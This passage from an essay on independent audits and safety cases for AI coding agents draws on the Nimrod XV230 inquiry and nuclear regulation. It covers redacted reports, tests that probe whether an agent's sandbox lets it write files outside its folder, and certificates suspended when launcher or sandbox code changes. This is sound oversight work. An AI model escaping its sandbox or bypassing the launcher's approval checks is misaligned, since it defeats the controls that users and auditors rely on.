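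Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets, or that a published report will show attackers where safeguards are weak. Much of the code for Codex and Gemini CLI is already public. For code that isn't, Brundage and colleagues suggest methods used in company mergers, such as isolated rooms and teams that can't pass on what they learn. The board would get the full report and the public a redacted one. The public report can leave out details of a flaw until most users have the fix, but it should state the scope of the audit and any requests the company refused, because customers need both to interpret the result.

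The worry that safety cases become mere paperwork has the most evidence behind it. In September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and missed the key dangers, although a separate company had acted as independent adviser. According to the inquiry's explanation, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, people assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a matter of ticking boxes. It is easy to make the same assumption about a coding agent that has run for a year without a reported disaster.

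Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturer was paid several hundred thousand pounds to write the Nimrod safety case. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft took no part, and few knew the case existed. Officials accepted it during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. Haddon-Cave also recalls an earlier rail inquiry, in which a witness complained that auditors "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happens in practice.

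Nuclear power, where the method began, has similar trouble. A review of Britain's nuclear rules for the government, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), calls for safety cases to be for operators' own use again, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval", according to Nuclear Engineering International. AI may make the problem worse. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-written documents can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system.

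Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable and recommends keeping them, but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to read and home-grown. This recommendation is a judgement based on close study of a failure, not a measurement of how many accidents the method prevents. For scaffolds, it suggests that the people who own the launcher should write the case, and that the outside auditor should check it but never write it. The auditor should also spend most of the time running tests, because a test that writes a file outside the folder will expose a false statement about the sandbox that repeated readings can miss.

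Auditors can also test people's understanding. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they can explain, predict and challenge the safety argument. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone. An auditor might ask the launcher's owner what happens if the approval record is missing, then delete the record to check the answer.

When software changes daily, even an honest and thorough audit can be out of date by the time the report appears. The two checks of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* were 78 days apart, and the version number rose by 76 between them. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse automatically after a material change, but acknowledge that there is no agreement on what counts as material for AI.

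A narrow claim makes it easier to decide whether the certificate still holds after a new release, since most releases don't touch the launcher, the sandbox or anything that could bypass them. The release system can compare fingerprints of those parts, repeat the auditor's tests and automatically suspend the certificate if a fingerprint or test result differs. For the team that makes 500 changes a week, ten of them to its most critical code, an auditor on a standing contract would need about 15 hours a week to read those ten changes and the code around them. Customers such as hospitals could stay on the last audited release and take only urgent security fixes until the auditor catches up.
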